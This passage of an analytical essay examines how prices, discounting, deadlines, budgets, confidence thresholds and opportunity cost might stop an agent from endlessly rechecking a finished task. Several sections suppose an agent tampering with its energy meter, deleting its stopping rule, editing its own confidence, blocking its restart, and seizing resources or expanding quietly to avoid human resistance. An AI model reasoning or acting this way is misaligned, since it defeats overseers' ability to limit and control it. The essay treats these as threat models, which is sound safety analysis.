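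The labels don't have to be precise. Over the range of stakes in the table, the recounting agent loses at most about 5.5 times as much as necessary when a label is ten times too low, and at most about 2.1 times as much when it is ten times too high. Even with the blurred camera, labelling stakes of 1 as 10 multiplies the loss by only about 3.4. Someone who can roughly tell low-stakes tasks from high-stakes ones could therefore remove most of the 98-fold loss that comes from scoring every task alike.

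## Can discounting, a deadline, a budget or a confidence threshold replace the price?

A designer who puts a price on checks has to choose a figure, and the figure works best when someone has labelled the stakes. Four other methods seem to avoid this work: shrinking the reward as the agent takes longer, setting a deadline, limiting the resources the agent can use, and letting it stop once it is sure enough.

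### Shrinking the reward with each check

Under discounting, each check multiplies the agent's final reward by a discount factor g, a number slightly below 1. (Some experiments with language-model agents discount rewards like this.) Suppose success is worth R, failure is worth 0, and a perfect check would reveal any error and let the agent repair it for free. If the agent halts now with confidence q, it expects q × R. If it checks first, it is certain to succeed but gets only g × R. It therefore halts when

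q > g

The paperclip agent is 90% sure of its count, so it runs the check if g is 0.95 and halts if g is 0.85.

R cancels out of the rule because it multiplies both sides, so an agent that is 90% sure of a shopping list and 90% sure of a pacemaker's software will either check both or check neither.

The same thing happens with ordinary recounts, which catch 90% of errors. The agent recounts while the odds of an error are above (1 − g) ÷ (g × d), where d is the share of errors a recount catches. With g at 0.998, the limit is about 0.0022. The odds start at 1 to 9 and fall tenfold with each clean result, so the agent makes two recounts, as it did at a price of 0.002. But it still makes two when the stakes are 1,000, although five would be right. This is because discounting acts like a price that grows with the reward, from about 0.002 per recount when success is worth 1 to about 2 when it is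 worth 1,000.

A charge proportional to the value of the order is sometimes correct. If each recount carries a 0.2% chance that the customer gives up and leaves, the expected loss from recounting is proportional to that value. Such a charge is wrong for a recount that uses a few seconds of camera time whatever the agent is counting.

The stakes cancel only because failure is worth exactly 0. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth −999, the stakes are again 1,000, but the agent makes five recounts, which is the right number. If success is worth 0 and failure is worth −1, discounting doesn't change the value of a success and makes a failure less bad, so the agent recounts forever at any discount factor, even if its recounts catch nothing. A price that the designer subtracts avoids this problem, because adding a constant to every outcome doesn't change the agent's choices.

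A designer could also discount by time instead of by check. A planet-sized counting machine that takes decades to build would then be worthless to the agent, but faster checking would become valuable. At a factor of 0.998 per second, an agent that needs a second for each recount makes two, and one that needs a tenth of a second makes three. An agent with a thousand cameras could make a thousand recounts in one second with the same discount as for a single recount. Discounting by time penalises a check for how long it takes, regardless of the resources it uses.

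The discount factor also has to stay constant. Suppose the agent instead divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t, which resembles how people often treat delays. Nine steps before the decision, a one-step check would multiply the discounted reward by 10/11, or about 0.91, so an agent that expects to be 80% sure by then plans to check. When the time comes, the same delay would halve the reward, so the agent skips the check. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to change its own discounting. With a constant factor, a one-step delay reduces the reward by the same proportion whenever it happens, so the agent's plans don't conflict.

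### Milk as soon as possible

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes a superintelligence called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia doesn't need to improve her own mind, hoard resources or take anyone apart for their atoms, and doing so would be irrational because it would delay the milk. Gallow uses the example to show that some goals give an agent no reason to seek power, then turns to the harder question of what an agent with randomly chosen desires would probably do.

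The paper also distinguishes between something being useful to have and being worth the trouble of getting. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to pursue it, given the time it would take and the chance of failing. Extra certainty can likewise be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow also points out that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so an armchair claim that checking will cost a superintelligence little is a claim about its desires.

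Sia wants to avoid delay only until the milk arrives. After that, nothing she does can delay the delivery. But she can still doubt that it happened, and she could turn the Earth into computers to make sure.

Suppose success is worth 1, multiplied by 0.99 for each minute before the milk arrives. Sia delivers it after 20 minutes, for a reward of 0.82. She thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she hallucinated the delivery. If she discovered this at the one-hour mark, she could deliver real milk 20 minutes later and still get 0.45. A perfect check at that point is worth 0.45 millionths, and checking doesn't reduce her reward, because if the milk did arrive, her 0.82 is already fixed. After a week, the value of a check has fallen to about 10⁻⁵⁰, but it is still above zero.

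The fix is to keep discounting until the agent halts. The reader who proposed "halt as quickly as possible" under *A Little Puzzle about Termination* had this in mind. With this change, another minute of checking would lower Sia's reward by about 0.008 and remove only a one-in-a-million doubt, so she halts.

"As quickly as possible" doesn't specify how much certainty the agent should give up to save a minute, so the designer has to set an exchange rate, which acts as a price. Discounting also gives the agent a new reason to delegate its checks. With a discount factor of 0.998 per recount, the paperclip agent can expect a reward of about 0.9952 if it works alone. If it could build a perfect helper in the time two recounts take and then halt, it would expect 0.9960. It would therefore prefer the helper, unless the designer also counts the helper's running time.

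### A deadline

If the goal is to make 32 paperclips today, the agent's recounts lose their value at midnight, because paperclips made later don't count. A goal of delivering milk within the next ten minutes works the same way. A short deadline also rules out slow investments such as Bostrom's self-copying probe.

A deadline reliably stops the agent only if the agent is certain that the deadline has passed. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is fast, it has a tiny reason to keep checking after the clock shows the deadline, and when checks are free, a tiny reason is enough. Adding even a very small price for each check solves this problem.

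A larger problem is that a deadline doesn't limit how much effort the agent makes before it. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. In Arbital's version, Mickey tells the broom to finish before 1pm, and the broom gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full. This goal is limited in space, time and utility. But as with the paperclips, the broom can't be certain it has succeeded, because its cameras or memory might be faulty, so another bucket always makes success slightly more probable. The broom therefore prefers more strenuous plans to less strenuous ones, up to the most effort it can make by 1pm.

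The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google, gives other reasons for the extra water. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

The broom pours an extra bucket to change the cauldron, not to learn about it, so the bucket is not a check. A price on checks alone would therefore not stop the broom from flooding the workshop. It could even make flooding more likely, because the price would apply to looking into the cauldron but not to pouring.

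A deadline limits the paperclip agent's recounts only by limiting its time. With ten minutes left and one recount per second, it can make 600. At a true cost of 0.002 each, they would total 1.2, more than the paperclips are worth. If it had only one second left, it could make a single recount and would accept a 1% chance of error, whether it was checking a pacemaker or a tray of paperclips. With either deadline, building more cameras would let it do more checks, so a deadline gives a capable agent a reason to gather resources quickly.

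The deadline also doesn't restrict what happens afterwards. Arbital notes that the broom could destroy the world after 1pm, because nothing in its goal forbids this. Machines that the agent built to help with the checking might keep running. A goal that repeats every year would give the agent a reason to avoid lasting damage, but that reason would come from the need to make next year's paperclips, not from the deadline.

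### A budget, and who measures it

A budget limits the effort itself. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, an article in a series on designing safe AI, proposes giving each task a finite amount of some resource, such as time, and completion criteria that the computer can always test.

Criteria like that are hard to write for physical tasks. No test can prove that there are 32 paperclips, so the criterion has to refer to a test result, such as a camera system's count of 32. An agent could meet it by holding a photograph of 32 paperclips in front of the camera.

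The budget itself doesn't need such criteria. If recounts are free but limited to two, the agent makes both (unless the first finds an error), because each has some value to it. It does this whatever the stakes. A budget on energy would also cover things that a price on checks doesn't, such as the broom's extra buckets.

One objection is that an agent trying to get the most out of its budget will try to measure exactly how close it is to the limit. Measuring takes resources, so the designer would have to limit those too, then limit the resources used to measure the second limit, and so on without end.

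This problem is less serious than it sounds if measuring counts toward the cap. Suppose the goal is to make 32 paperclips using no more than 100 kilowatt-hours, including the energy for meter readings. Each reading then uses some of the energy it measures. Since the agent can't recover energy it has used, a reading can only help it decide whether to use more. Once the agent is nearly sure it has made the 32 paperclips, it can avoid that decision by halting.

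The regress does begin if measuring is exempt from the cap, or if the agent can correct an overrun. For example, if the cap is on net energy use, an agent that is unsure of its total could build more solar panels in case it has exceeded the cap, and then be unsure whether the panels work.

A meter outside the agent avoids the regress. Suppose a circuit breaker cuts the agent's power after 100 kilowatt-hours, and the agent's goal doesn't mention energy. The agent then doesn't need to prove that it stayed within the limit, so it has no reason to keep measuring its use.

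The agent also has no reason to respect the limit. After two clean recounts, the paperclip agent's doubt is about 0.0011, so more energy for recounting is worth up to 0.0011 to it. That is not much, but the agent loses nothing under its own goal by finding another socket or persuading someone to reset the breaker. The meter works only if the agent can't get power, or get checks done, without going through the meter. Putting the meter's reading into the agent's goal would restore a reason to stay under 100, but the easiest way to keep the reading low might be to tamper with the meter.

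### When a limit is better than a price

Economists have long compared limits with prices. In Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), a planner wants a firm to produce the right amount of something, such as clean air. The planner can order a quantity, or set a price and let the firm choose how much to produce. If the planner knew all the costs and benefits, either method could give the same result. The results differ because the firm learns its own costs, while the planner has to choose without knowing them.

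When marginal costs and benefits are roughly straight lines near the best quantity, the expected advantage of the price is

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with output, and B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes with output, which is negative because marginal benefit falls. Setting a price is better if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls. Otherwise, setting a quantity is better.

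Weitzman wrote about firms and pollution, and the paper does not apply its result to an AI agent's checks. In that application, the good being produced is restraint, meaning checks that the agent doesn't make. Restraint loses the value of those checks, which the agent can estimate better than the designer can, but avoids the harm they would have done. A price therefore suits harm that grows evenly as checks increase, and a cap suits harm that rises steeply.

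Suppose the first unit of energy an agent spends on checking is worth about 10 to its task, and each further unit is worth 1 less. On half its tasks the agent has more doubt than usual, and every unit is worth 2 more, while on the other half every unit is worth 2 less. The agent knows which kind of task it has, but the designer doesn't. In both rows of the table, the best single price is 4 per unit and the best single cap is 6 units. "Avoidable loss" compares the result with what the designer would have chosen if they had known the kind of task.

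| Harm from one more unit | Units used at a price of 4 | Avoidable loss with the price | Units used with a cap of 6 | Avoidable loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 4 | 4 or 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0 up to 4 units, then rising by 2 per unit | 4 or 8 | 2.67 | 6 | 0.67 |

Grid electricity is like the top row, at least in ordinary amounts. A shared test server that works up to a certain load and then crashes is closer to the bottom row. Weitzman's example of a steep change is the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. Checks that take over the resources people live on surely belong with the server and the river, so the planet-sized counting machine needs a cap.

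The choice between a price and a cap also depends on the quality of the checks. When recounts are good, the value of each additional one falls so quickly that the choice hardly matters. With the blurred camera, each recount is worth almost as much as the one before, so raising the price from one millionth to 0.002 takes the agent from 698 recounts to none. Weitzman warns that a price is dangerous in this situation, because a tiny miscalculation leads to far too much or far too little. He finds more ways for a price to go disastrously wrong than for a quantity.

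A cap also works better than a fixed price if the agent is most inclined to check when checking does the most harm. During an outage, for instance, an agent is unsure of many things about a server, and its test queries are most likely to make things worse. At a fixed price, it would send more of them.

The case for a price is stronger when an agent has many separate tasks. Weitzman shows that a single price becomes more attractive as the number of independent producers grows, because each producer adjusts to its own costs. Similarly, with one price an agent can make more checks on the tasks that need them, whereas separate caps would give each task the same number.

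All of this assumes that the agent knows which tasks need checking. If its doubts are mostly noise, a price makes the amount of checking depend on that noise, and a cap is better whatever the shape of the harm. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested could barely tell their good patches from their bad ones, so a designer would gain little by letting them respond to a price. A designer can also combine the two devices by charging for each check and setting a cap well above the usual number, though Weitzman leaves mixed schemes aside for simplicity.

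### Letting the agent halt when it is sure enough

A confidence threshold seems to need neither a price nor a meter. The agent checks until it is, say, 99.8% sure and then halts. For the recounting agent, though, every price already implies a threshold, because the agent halts when

doubt ≤ price ÷ (stakes × detection rate)

With a price of 0.002, stakes of 1 and a detection rate of 90%, it stops once its doubt is below 0.0022, or about 99.78% confidence. If the stakes rise to 1,000, it must be 99.99978% sure. With the blurred camera and stakes of 1, it needs to be only 80% sure, because further recounts are hardly worth making.

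A fixed threshold does not adjust for these differences. In the next table, each device leads to two recounts on the standard task, and the true cost of a recount is always 0.002. The last column adds a 1% chance that the agent misread the order, which no recount can reveal.

| Device | Standard task | Stakes of 1,000 | Blurred camera | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.002, stakes known | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
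| Discount factor of 0.998 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cap of two free recounts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Threshold of 99.8% | 2 | 2 | 400 | no end |

The price gives the right number in every column. The threshold does worst when the checks are poor, because the agent keeps checking until it is 99.8% sure, whether or not the extra checks are worthwhile. If it might have misread the order, recounting can never make it more than about 99% sure, so a threshold meant to prevent endless checking can cause it.

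*A Little Puzzle about Termination* addresses a different worry. An agent whose goal is to be 99.8% sure it has made the paperclips might doubt that it is 99.8% sure, then doubt its estimate of that doubt, and so on without end. The post answers that the agent only has to be 99.8% sure and doesn't have to know that it is, just as a thermostat switches off the heating when its reading passes 20 degrees without first confirming the reading. One commenter observed that five minutes ago you were certain the Sun wouldn't disappear, although you probably weren't thinking about your certainty.

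This stops the regress if the threshold is a line in the agent's program that ends the run. Other commenters asked what would happen if the agent knew about that line. Because its goal is still to make success as probable as possible, it might try to avoid being stopped, for instance by building a second counting machine before it makes the recount that would take it past 99.8%. If it can rewrite itself, it might delete the line.

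Putting the threshold into the agent's utility function removes the reason to delete it but makes the agent care about its own beliefs, which it can change without touching the paperclips. For an honest Bayesian agent, a check alone never raises confidence on average, because the chance of a bad result offsets the chance of a good one, so only the repairs raise it. An agent that wants to be confident could skip the repairs and edit the confidence level in its memory, or avoid looking at anything that might show 31 paperclips.

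A satisficer is an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches some target. If it values each paperclip at 1 and its target is 9, it is content when it is 90% sure of having made ten. Another objection, from Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), is that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach any achievable target by turning into a maximiser. A maximiser's expected utility is at least as high as a satisficer's, and rewriting itself may be simpler than working out a complicated plan.

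A commenter gave an example in which this is the satisficer's only good option. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9, which meets it. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss. Someone replied that a satisficer that chose whole strategies in advance could plan to refuse the 9. It wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would still be acting like a maximiser.

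Other readers asked why an agent that had already reached its target would change. Armstrong's argument is weaker in that case. An agent that is 99.9% sure of its paperclips, with a threshold of 99.8%, has no reason to become a maximiser, but nothing stops it either, since it would still meet the threshold. The danger is greater at the start of the task, when the agent has made no paperclips and becoming a maximiser to make them is one of the plans that would meet the threshold.

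Another reader objected that the agent's satisfaction should be part of its utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing. Such an agent would have no reason to want to become a maximiser. Armstrong replied that such an agent already was a maximiser, but of a bounded utility, and that the rest of the disagreement was about words. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips has this kind of utility function, and it never stops recounting them.

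Arbital's discussion of thresholds is more hopeful. If the broom accepts any plan that gives at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron, it can carry out a reasonable plan and then stop, because it doesn't prefer plans that take ever more effort. But flooding the workshop also meets that threshold, so the broom may do that instead. Arbital adds that every part of the system would need similar limits. A process inside the broom that tried to save as much memory as possible could be open-ended even if the main goal was not.

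A threshold of this kind makes extra effort unnecessary but doesn't rule it out, so the agent needs another rule for choosing among the plans that pass. One suggestion under *A Little Puzzle about Termination* was to choose at random, perhaps with a preference for doing nothing. That would work for the agent that has finished its paperclips, because doing nothing passes, but an agent that hasn't started yet might pick the flood. The natural alternative is to choose the passing plan that uses up or puts at risk the least, which requires the agent to know how much each plan uses up and puts at risk.

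## Can the price come from what checking really costs the agent?

An agent can choose the plan that uses the fewest resources only if it knows what each plan uses. It can often work out unaided how much of its own time a plan uses and what that time is worth. While it recounts one tray of paperclips, for example, it isn't making the next. The opportunity cost of the recount is the value of the best thing it could have done with that time instead. An agent with other work to do bears this cost even if the designer deducts nothing for checking.

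### What a minute is worth

Foraging animals have a similar choice to make. A bird on a berry bush finds fewer berries each minute, and eventually it does better by flying to the next bush. The biologist Eric Charnov worked out the best moment to leave in 1976, and the result is known as the marginal value theorem. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, give the rule for a habitat where all the patches of food are alike. If T is the travel time between patches and F(t) is the total gain after time t on a patch, the animal should leave at the time t* when

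F′(t*) = F(t*) ÷ (T + t*)

The left side is the animal's current rate of gain, and the right side is its average rate over the whole cycle, including travel. Staying raises the average while the current rate is above it and lowers the average once the current rate falls below it.

Some gains come in separate harvests. *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* applies the theorem to people picking apples, who should change trees when the next harvest is likely to yield less than the average reward rate multiplied by the time a harvest takes. For an agent with a queue of tasks, the rule becomes: stop checking when

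value of the next check < average reward per minute × minutes the check takes

The right side works like a price, but no designer has to choose it. A rule about food can reasonably be applied to checks, since Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) count searching the Internet for information as a foraging problem in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*.

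Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, use the same quantity to explain why hungry rats hurry. Their simulated rat chooses an action, such as pressing a lever, and also how long to take over it. If the rat's average reward is R per second, an action that lasts τ seconds has an opportunity cost of τ × R, which they call "the cost of sloth". Acting faster takes more effort. If the effort costs C ÷ τ, the total of the two costs is lowest when τ = √(C ÷ R), so a fourfold rise in the average reward halves the best time. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, which raises R, so it should rush everything, even grooming. (Niv and colleagues also propose that dopamine levels in the brain report the average reward. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) disputes that part, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.)

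### A queue of paperclip batches

Suppose the paperclip agent always has another batch to make. As before, one batch in ten starts with a wrong count, and a recount catches nine errors in ten. Each recount takes half a minute, and repairs take no time. A correct batch is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0.

If a batch takes 10 minutes to make, the agent earns 0.9 ÷ 10 = 0.09 per minute without recounting. With one recount it earns 0.99 ÷ 10.5 = 0.0943. A second recount, which it makes only if the first finds nothing, lowers the average to 0.0912. One recount is therefore best, and the implied price of a recount is half a minute's earnings at that rate, or 0.047. The first recount is worth more than this price, at 0.09, while the second is worth only 0.0099.

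| Time to make a batch | Most recounts the agent should make | Average reward per minute | Implied price of a recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 0.0943 | 0.047 |
| 100 minutes | 2 | 0.0099 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 minutes | 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |

The agent's counting is equally reliable in every row. It should check a slow batch more because each minute of its time earns less, just as an animal should stay longer on a patch when the next one is farther away. A fixed price of 0.047 would be right for the ten-minute batches but too high for the 100-minute ones.

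Each tenfold increase in the time to make a batch adds one recount, so the number of recounts again grows logarithmically. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* gives the continuous version. If the reward rate on a patch starts at r₀ and decays exponentially at rate g, and the average reward rate is ρ, the best time to leave is log(r₀ ÷ ρ) ÷ g.

Making every batch 1,000 times as valuable doesn't change how much recounting is worthwhile, because the value of a recount and the value of a minute both rise by a factor of 1,000. Calcagno and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all the patches are alike. They also find that when patches differ, improving one kind shortens the best stay on all the others.

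The same thing happens to the agent if half of its ten-minute batches become worth 10 and it has to take orders as they come. Its average reward rises to about 0.53 per minute, so the implied price of a half-minute recount rises to 0.26. A first recount of a valuable batch is worth 0.9, so the agent still does it. A first recount of an ordinary batch is worth only 0.09, so the agent now ships ordinary batches unchecked, although nothing about them has changed. This is the right decision if the rewards are right, because the half-minute is worth more elsewhere. One price per minute can therefore suit tasks with different stakes, provided the agent's reward includes those stakes.

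Opportunity cost can't correct for harm that the reward omits. Suppose a wrong batch also does 9 units of damage to the customer's machinery, raising the stakes to 10. With that damage counted, two recounts are best for ten-minute batches. An agent rewarded only for correct batches still makes only one recount, and its high earnings per minute give it a reason to rush.

### Finding the average

The agent has to find the price, even though nobody has to set it. *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* lists as one of the theorem's assumptions that the forager already knows how profitable a patch is. The average reward also depends partly on the agent's own stopping rule, so the agent can't look it up before deciding when to stop.

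The agent can usually find the right price by trial. Suppose the agent with ten-minute batches starts by guessing that a recount costs it 0.002. It makes up to two recounts and earns 0.0912 per minute, which implies a price of 0.046 per recount. At that price it makes one recount and earns 0.0943 per minute. The implied price is now 0.047, and the agent still makes one recount, so it has found the best rule.

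This fails if the agent starts by guessing that its time is worth nothing. It then recounts the first batch forever, earns nothing, and concludes that its guess was correct. The designer therefore has to supply a first guess above zero, though it doesn't need to be very accurate.

A moderately wrong price reduces the agent's reward only slightly. If the agent moves from ten-minute to 100-minute batches and keeps using the old price, it makes one recount when it should make up to two, and loses about 0.5% of its average reward. If it moves from 100-minute to ten-minute batches and keeps the old price, it loses about 3%.

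The rule for leaving a patch is also a one-step rule, so an agent that follows it can stop checking too early when two checks are useful only together. In that case, the agent has to compare the combined value of both checks with what it would earn in the time they take.

### When nothing is waiting

The price falls to zero when the agent has no next task. Bostrom's agent has made its 32 paperclips and has no other goal, so its average reward from doing other things is zero, and so is the opportunity cost of another recount.

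A long wait between tasks has the same effect. If a batch takes ten minutes to make and the next order won't arrive for another 100, the agent can make 200 recounts in between without delaying anything. A long task doesn't have this effect, because even when a batch takes 100 minutes to make, every recount delays the next batch. A queue therefore limits an agent's checking only while there are tasks in it.

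Having several goals doesn't solve the problem if all of them are bounded. An agent with fifty small jobs has a reason to move on from the first, but after the fiftieth it can go back and recheck all of them. An open-ended goal would always give it something better to do, but would also give it an unlimited use for resources, which the bounded goal was meant to prevent.

The designer could instead reward the agent for time spent switched off. At 0.004 per minute, the agent would lose 0.002 in reward by doing a half-minute recount. But somebody has to set this rate, and unless the designer limits the total reward, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from ever switching it back on.

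Even a full queue doesn't set a price for checks that don't take up the agent's time. Niv and colleagues assume that the rat finishes each action before starting another, which they call the critical simplification in their model. But a software agent may be able to start the next batch while a separate camera recounts the last one. The recount then costs the agent only what it could have done with the camera, which is nothing if it has no other use for it.

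The same is true of whatever other people would have done with the resources. If an agent takes over a town's power station to run a counting machine, the town's loss of electricity isn't an opportunity cost to the agent unless its utility depends on the town.

### A goal that repeats every year

Even an agent with no other tasks waiting might have a reason not to seize resources, if doing so could spoil its future work. Suppose its goal is to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. It has finished this year's, and it could take over the Earth to check them better. That might provoke people to resist, and they might succeed, particularly against an early system. It might also set off an unforeseen geological disaster or anger an omnipotent Creator. None of these is very likely, but the argument is that each is more likely than a miscount after thousands of recounts, and any could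 ruin next year's production.

This reason is weak or absent for an agent with a single finished job. If the paperclips are already in the box, shutting the agent down removes only its chance to fix an error that probably isn't there.

For the yearly agent, let r be the chance that taking over the Earth ends production for good, and let ε be how much the takeover would reduce the agent's doubt about one year's count. Suppose each correct year is worth 1 and N years remain. If the seized machinery would check only this year's paperclips, the agent gains ε against an expected loss of r × N, so it holds back whenever r > ε ÷ N. That threshold falls as N grows, so a longer future seems to make the agent much safer.

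But the machinery would still be there next year, and could check the paperclips every year after that. The gain is then about ε × (N + 1), and the agent holds back only if

r > ε × (N + 1) ÷ N

With 100 years remaining, r has to be about 1% larger than ε. The length of the future almost cancels out, so the answer depends mainly on whether ruin is more likely than a miscount.

For an early system it almost certainly is. If a takeover had a 1% chance of ending production and would remove a one-in-a-million doubt, the risk would outweigh the benefit by about 10,000 to 1. But r depends on how well people can resist. An agent whose takeover had only a one-in-a-billion chance of failure would not have this reason to avoid removing the same doubt.

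A more capable agent might also count better, which lowers ε. The restraint lasts only if ε falls at least as fast as r, and there is no obvious reason it should. The danger from people could drop abruptly once they could no longer resist effectively, while the agent would still doubt its own sensors and memory until it built something to check them with. Better knowledge of geology would also reduce the second risk. The Creator is harder to rule out, but might equally disapprove of careless counting.

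The agent can also look for a plan with a smaller r. People are unlikely to fight over a few extra servers each month or a probe sent to an asteroid. The risk of resistance is a much stronger reason against openly seizing the planet than against expanding quietly, and quiet expansion also provides better tests.

Repeating the goal every year also gives the agent new reasons to build, because it lengthens the agent's time horizon. *Superintelligence 12* pointed out that short horizons make long-term investments less valuable. Suppose new infrastructure would use up half a year's output, carry a 0.1% chance of ending production, and cut the chance of failure in any year from 1% to 0.1%. With one year left, the benefit is 0.009 years of output, far less than the half-year used up. With 100 years left, the benefit is about 0.9 and the expected loss about 0.6, so the agent should build. It would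 do so to keep the factory running, whatever it thinks of the count.

Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* describes a different source of restraint. A paperclip-making AI that wants more power may have to create a more powerful AI to get it. It would then have the same difficulty controlling its creation that people have controlling AI, and the creation might take the resources the first AI wanted for paperclips. In Gans's model, the first AI may therefore refrain from developing such power, under certain assumptions about how AIs improve themselves. A planet-sized counting machine would carry this risk if a clever new AI ran it, even if people could no longer resist, but not if the machine were simple or the agent knew how to control the new AI.

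### The cost of working out the cost

An agent that uses opportunity cost has to estimate its average reward, the value of the next check and how long that check will take, and making these estimates also takes time. Sezener gives the example of a chess player in a tournament who thinks that moving a certain pawn is best but isn't sure. She can think longer or save the time for later in the game. If she thinks longer, she has to decide whether to examine the pawn move again, study her second choice or look for something new, and making that decision also uses up her time.

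If the designer penalizes only recounts, the agent could spend hours deciding whether a half-minute recount is worthwhile. Penalizing all the time the agent uses avoids this in principle, because a minute of thought delays the next batch as much as a minute of counting.

Hansson and Mayer (1988), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, look at what happens when an agent wants the best possible solution and cares how much effort it takes to find. They compare three agents:

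- One has limited resources, like a robot that has to deliver an office's post within an eight-hour day. For a large enough building, proving that its route is the best would take longer than the day.
- One has unlimited resources but prefers to use less of them.
- One has unlimited resources and doesn't care how much it uses. A program that never finished would satisfy this agent, so Hansson and Mayer decline to call it a problem-solver.

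The last of these is close to Bostrom's agent, except that Bostrom's agent does want its 32 paperclips to exist. It just has no preference for being done with them.

An agent that could use unlimited resources but would like to save them faces a paradox. Suppose it wants a short route through a maze of streets, and each junction it examines on the map makes the solution slightly worse. The best possible search examines only the junctions on the best route. But an agent that searched this way couldn't know that no alternative was shorter, because it wouldn't have looked at any. Looking at them would make the solution worse, so the agent could guarantee the best solution only if it knew the best route before it started.

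The paperclip agent is in the same position. The best possible outcome is a correct count with no recounts, so any recount to confirm the count rules this outcome out. But the paradox applies only to guarantees. The agent can still choose the plan with the best average result, as Hansson and Mayer recommend. They compare this choice to a general choosing between two colonels, one who promises a brilliant, safe battle plan in three days and one who promises a riskier plan in under three hours. The general can't wait to compare the finished plans, so he has to choose a colonel, and if time is short enough he should choose the quick one.

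Choosing the best colonel takes time too, and so does deciding how long to spend choosing. Sezener explains that making the best decision at one level can require a lot of computation at the level above, which then needs its own supervisor. A moderate amount of planning can still do better than either perfect planning or none. Sezener compares this to training a neural network. Changing the network's weights at random takes almost no computation but works badly. Newton's method calculates a locally ideal step but needs a lot of computation to do so. Stochastic gradient descent takes many imprecise steps that each need little computation, and it often does best.

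In the batch example, calculating the best rule may be worth little. For an agent that makes 100-minute batches and always recounts once, the best rule allows a second recount, but if working this out took more than about 28 seconds per batch, the agent would earn more by keeping its rough rule. For an agent with ten-minute batches that always allows two recounts, the limit is about 21 seconds. The agent can spend longer on the calculation if it will use the answer for many batches, so the regress is most troublesome for jobs that it does only once.

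Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, put the cost of deciding into the objective itself. Their example is an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared every escape route. In their model, an agent starts with habitual probabilities p₀ of taking each action x, and can change them to new probabilities p. It chooses p to maximise

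Σₓ p(x) × U(x) − (1 ÷ β) × Σₓ p(x) × log(p(x) ÷ p₀(x))

The first sum is expected utility, where U(x) is the utility of action x. The second measures how far the agent moves from its habits, and 1 ÷ β converts that distance into utility. If β is very large, moving away from habit subtracts almost no utility, and the agent always picks the best action. If β is close to zero, the agent follows habit. In between, the best p(x) is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(β × U(x)).

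Suppose the paperclip agent's habit is to recount or halt with equal probability, the price of a recount is 0.002, and β is 100. Looking one recount ahead, the agent makes the first recount, which is worth far more than its price, more than 99.9% of the time. It makes the second about 69% of the time and the third, which isn't worth making, about 47% of the time, so its choices are most random where a mistake does the least harm.

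This still requires choosing a value for 1 ÷ β, the price on deciding, which may differ from one system to another. Ortega and Braun point out that setting a molecule, a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions may fix the same amount of information but takes very different amounts of work.

A rough rule also works only as well as it fits the job. "Always recount once" wastes less than half a minute on a 100-minute batch of paperclips. But if a wrong batch did as much harm as 1,000 good ones did good, the 1% chance of error left after the recount would mean an expected loss of about ten good batches' worth of utility each time, and several minutes of thought would be worthwhile.

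## What do language-model agents do when checking has a price?

A language-model agent works out the value of a check only if its prompt or training leads it to. It checks by writing commands to run a test, search for a document or ask the user a question. A designer can state a price for these commands in the prompt and hope the model takes it into account, or train the model on a reward that shrinks with every check. Researchers have tried both, mostly on tasks short enough that they could work out the right amount of checking.

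### Three tasks with a shrinking reward

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three tasks. In each task, a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Every check multiplies the reward by a discount factor, so a lower factor means that each check reduces the reward more.

- In the box task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can check whether a box holds it, or commit to a box and end the game.
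- In the question-answering task, the agent can answer a factual question from memory or first retrieve a document. It can retrieve only once.
- In the file-reading task, the agent has to write code that reads a data file without knowing the file's format. It can test one feature of the format at a time, or run its code and see what happens. Both actions shrink the reward.

One version of the agent received only the task and the price of checking. The other also received an estimate of the relevant probabilities, such as its chance of answering the question from memory.

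Failure is worth 0, so the stakes cancel out, as they do for the paperclip agent when its reward is discounted. The experiments can therefore show whether an agent responds to the price of checking and to its own uncertainty, but not whether it checks more when a mistake would do more harm.

### Which box has the prize?

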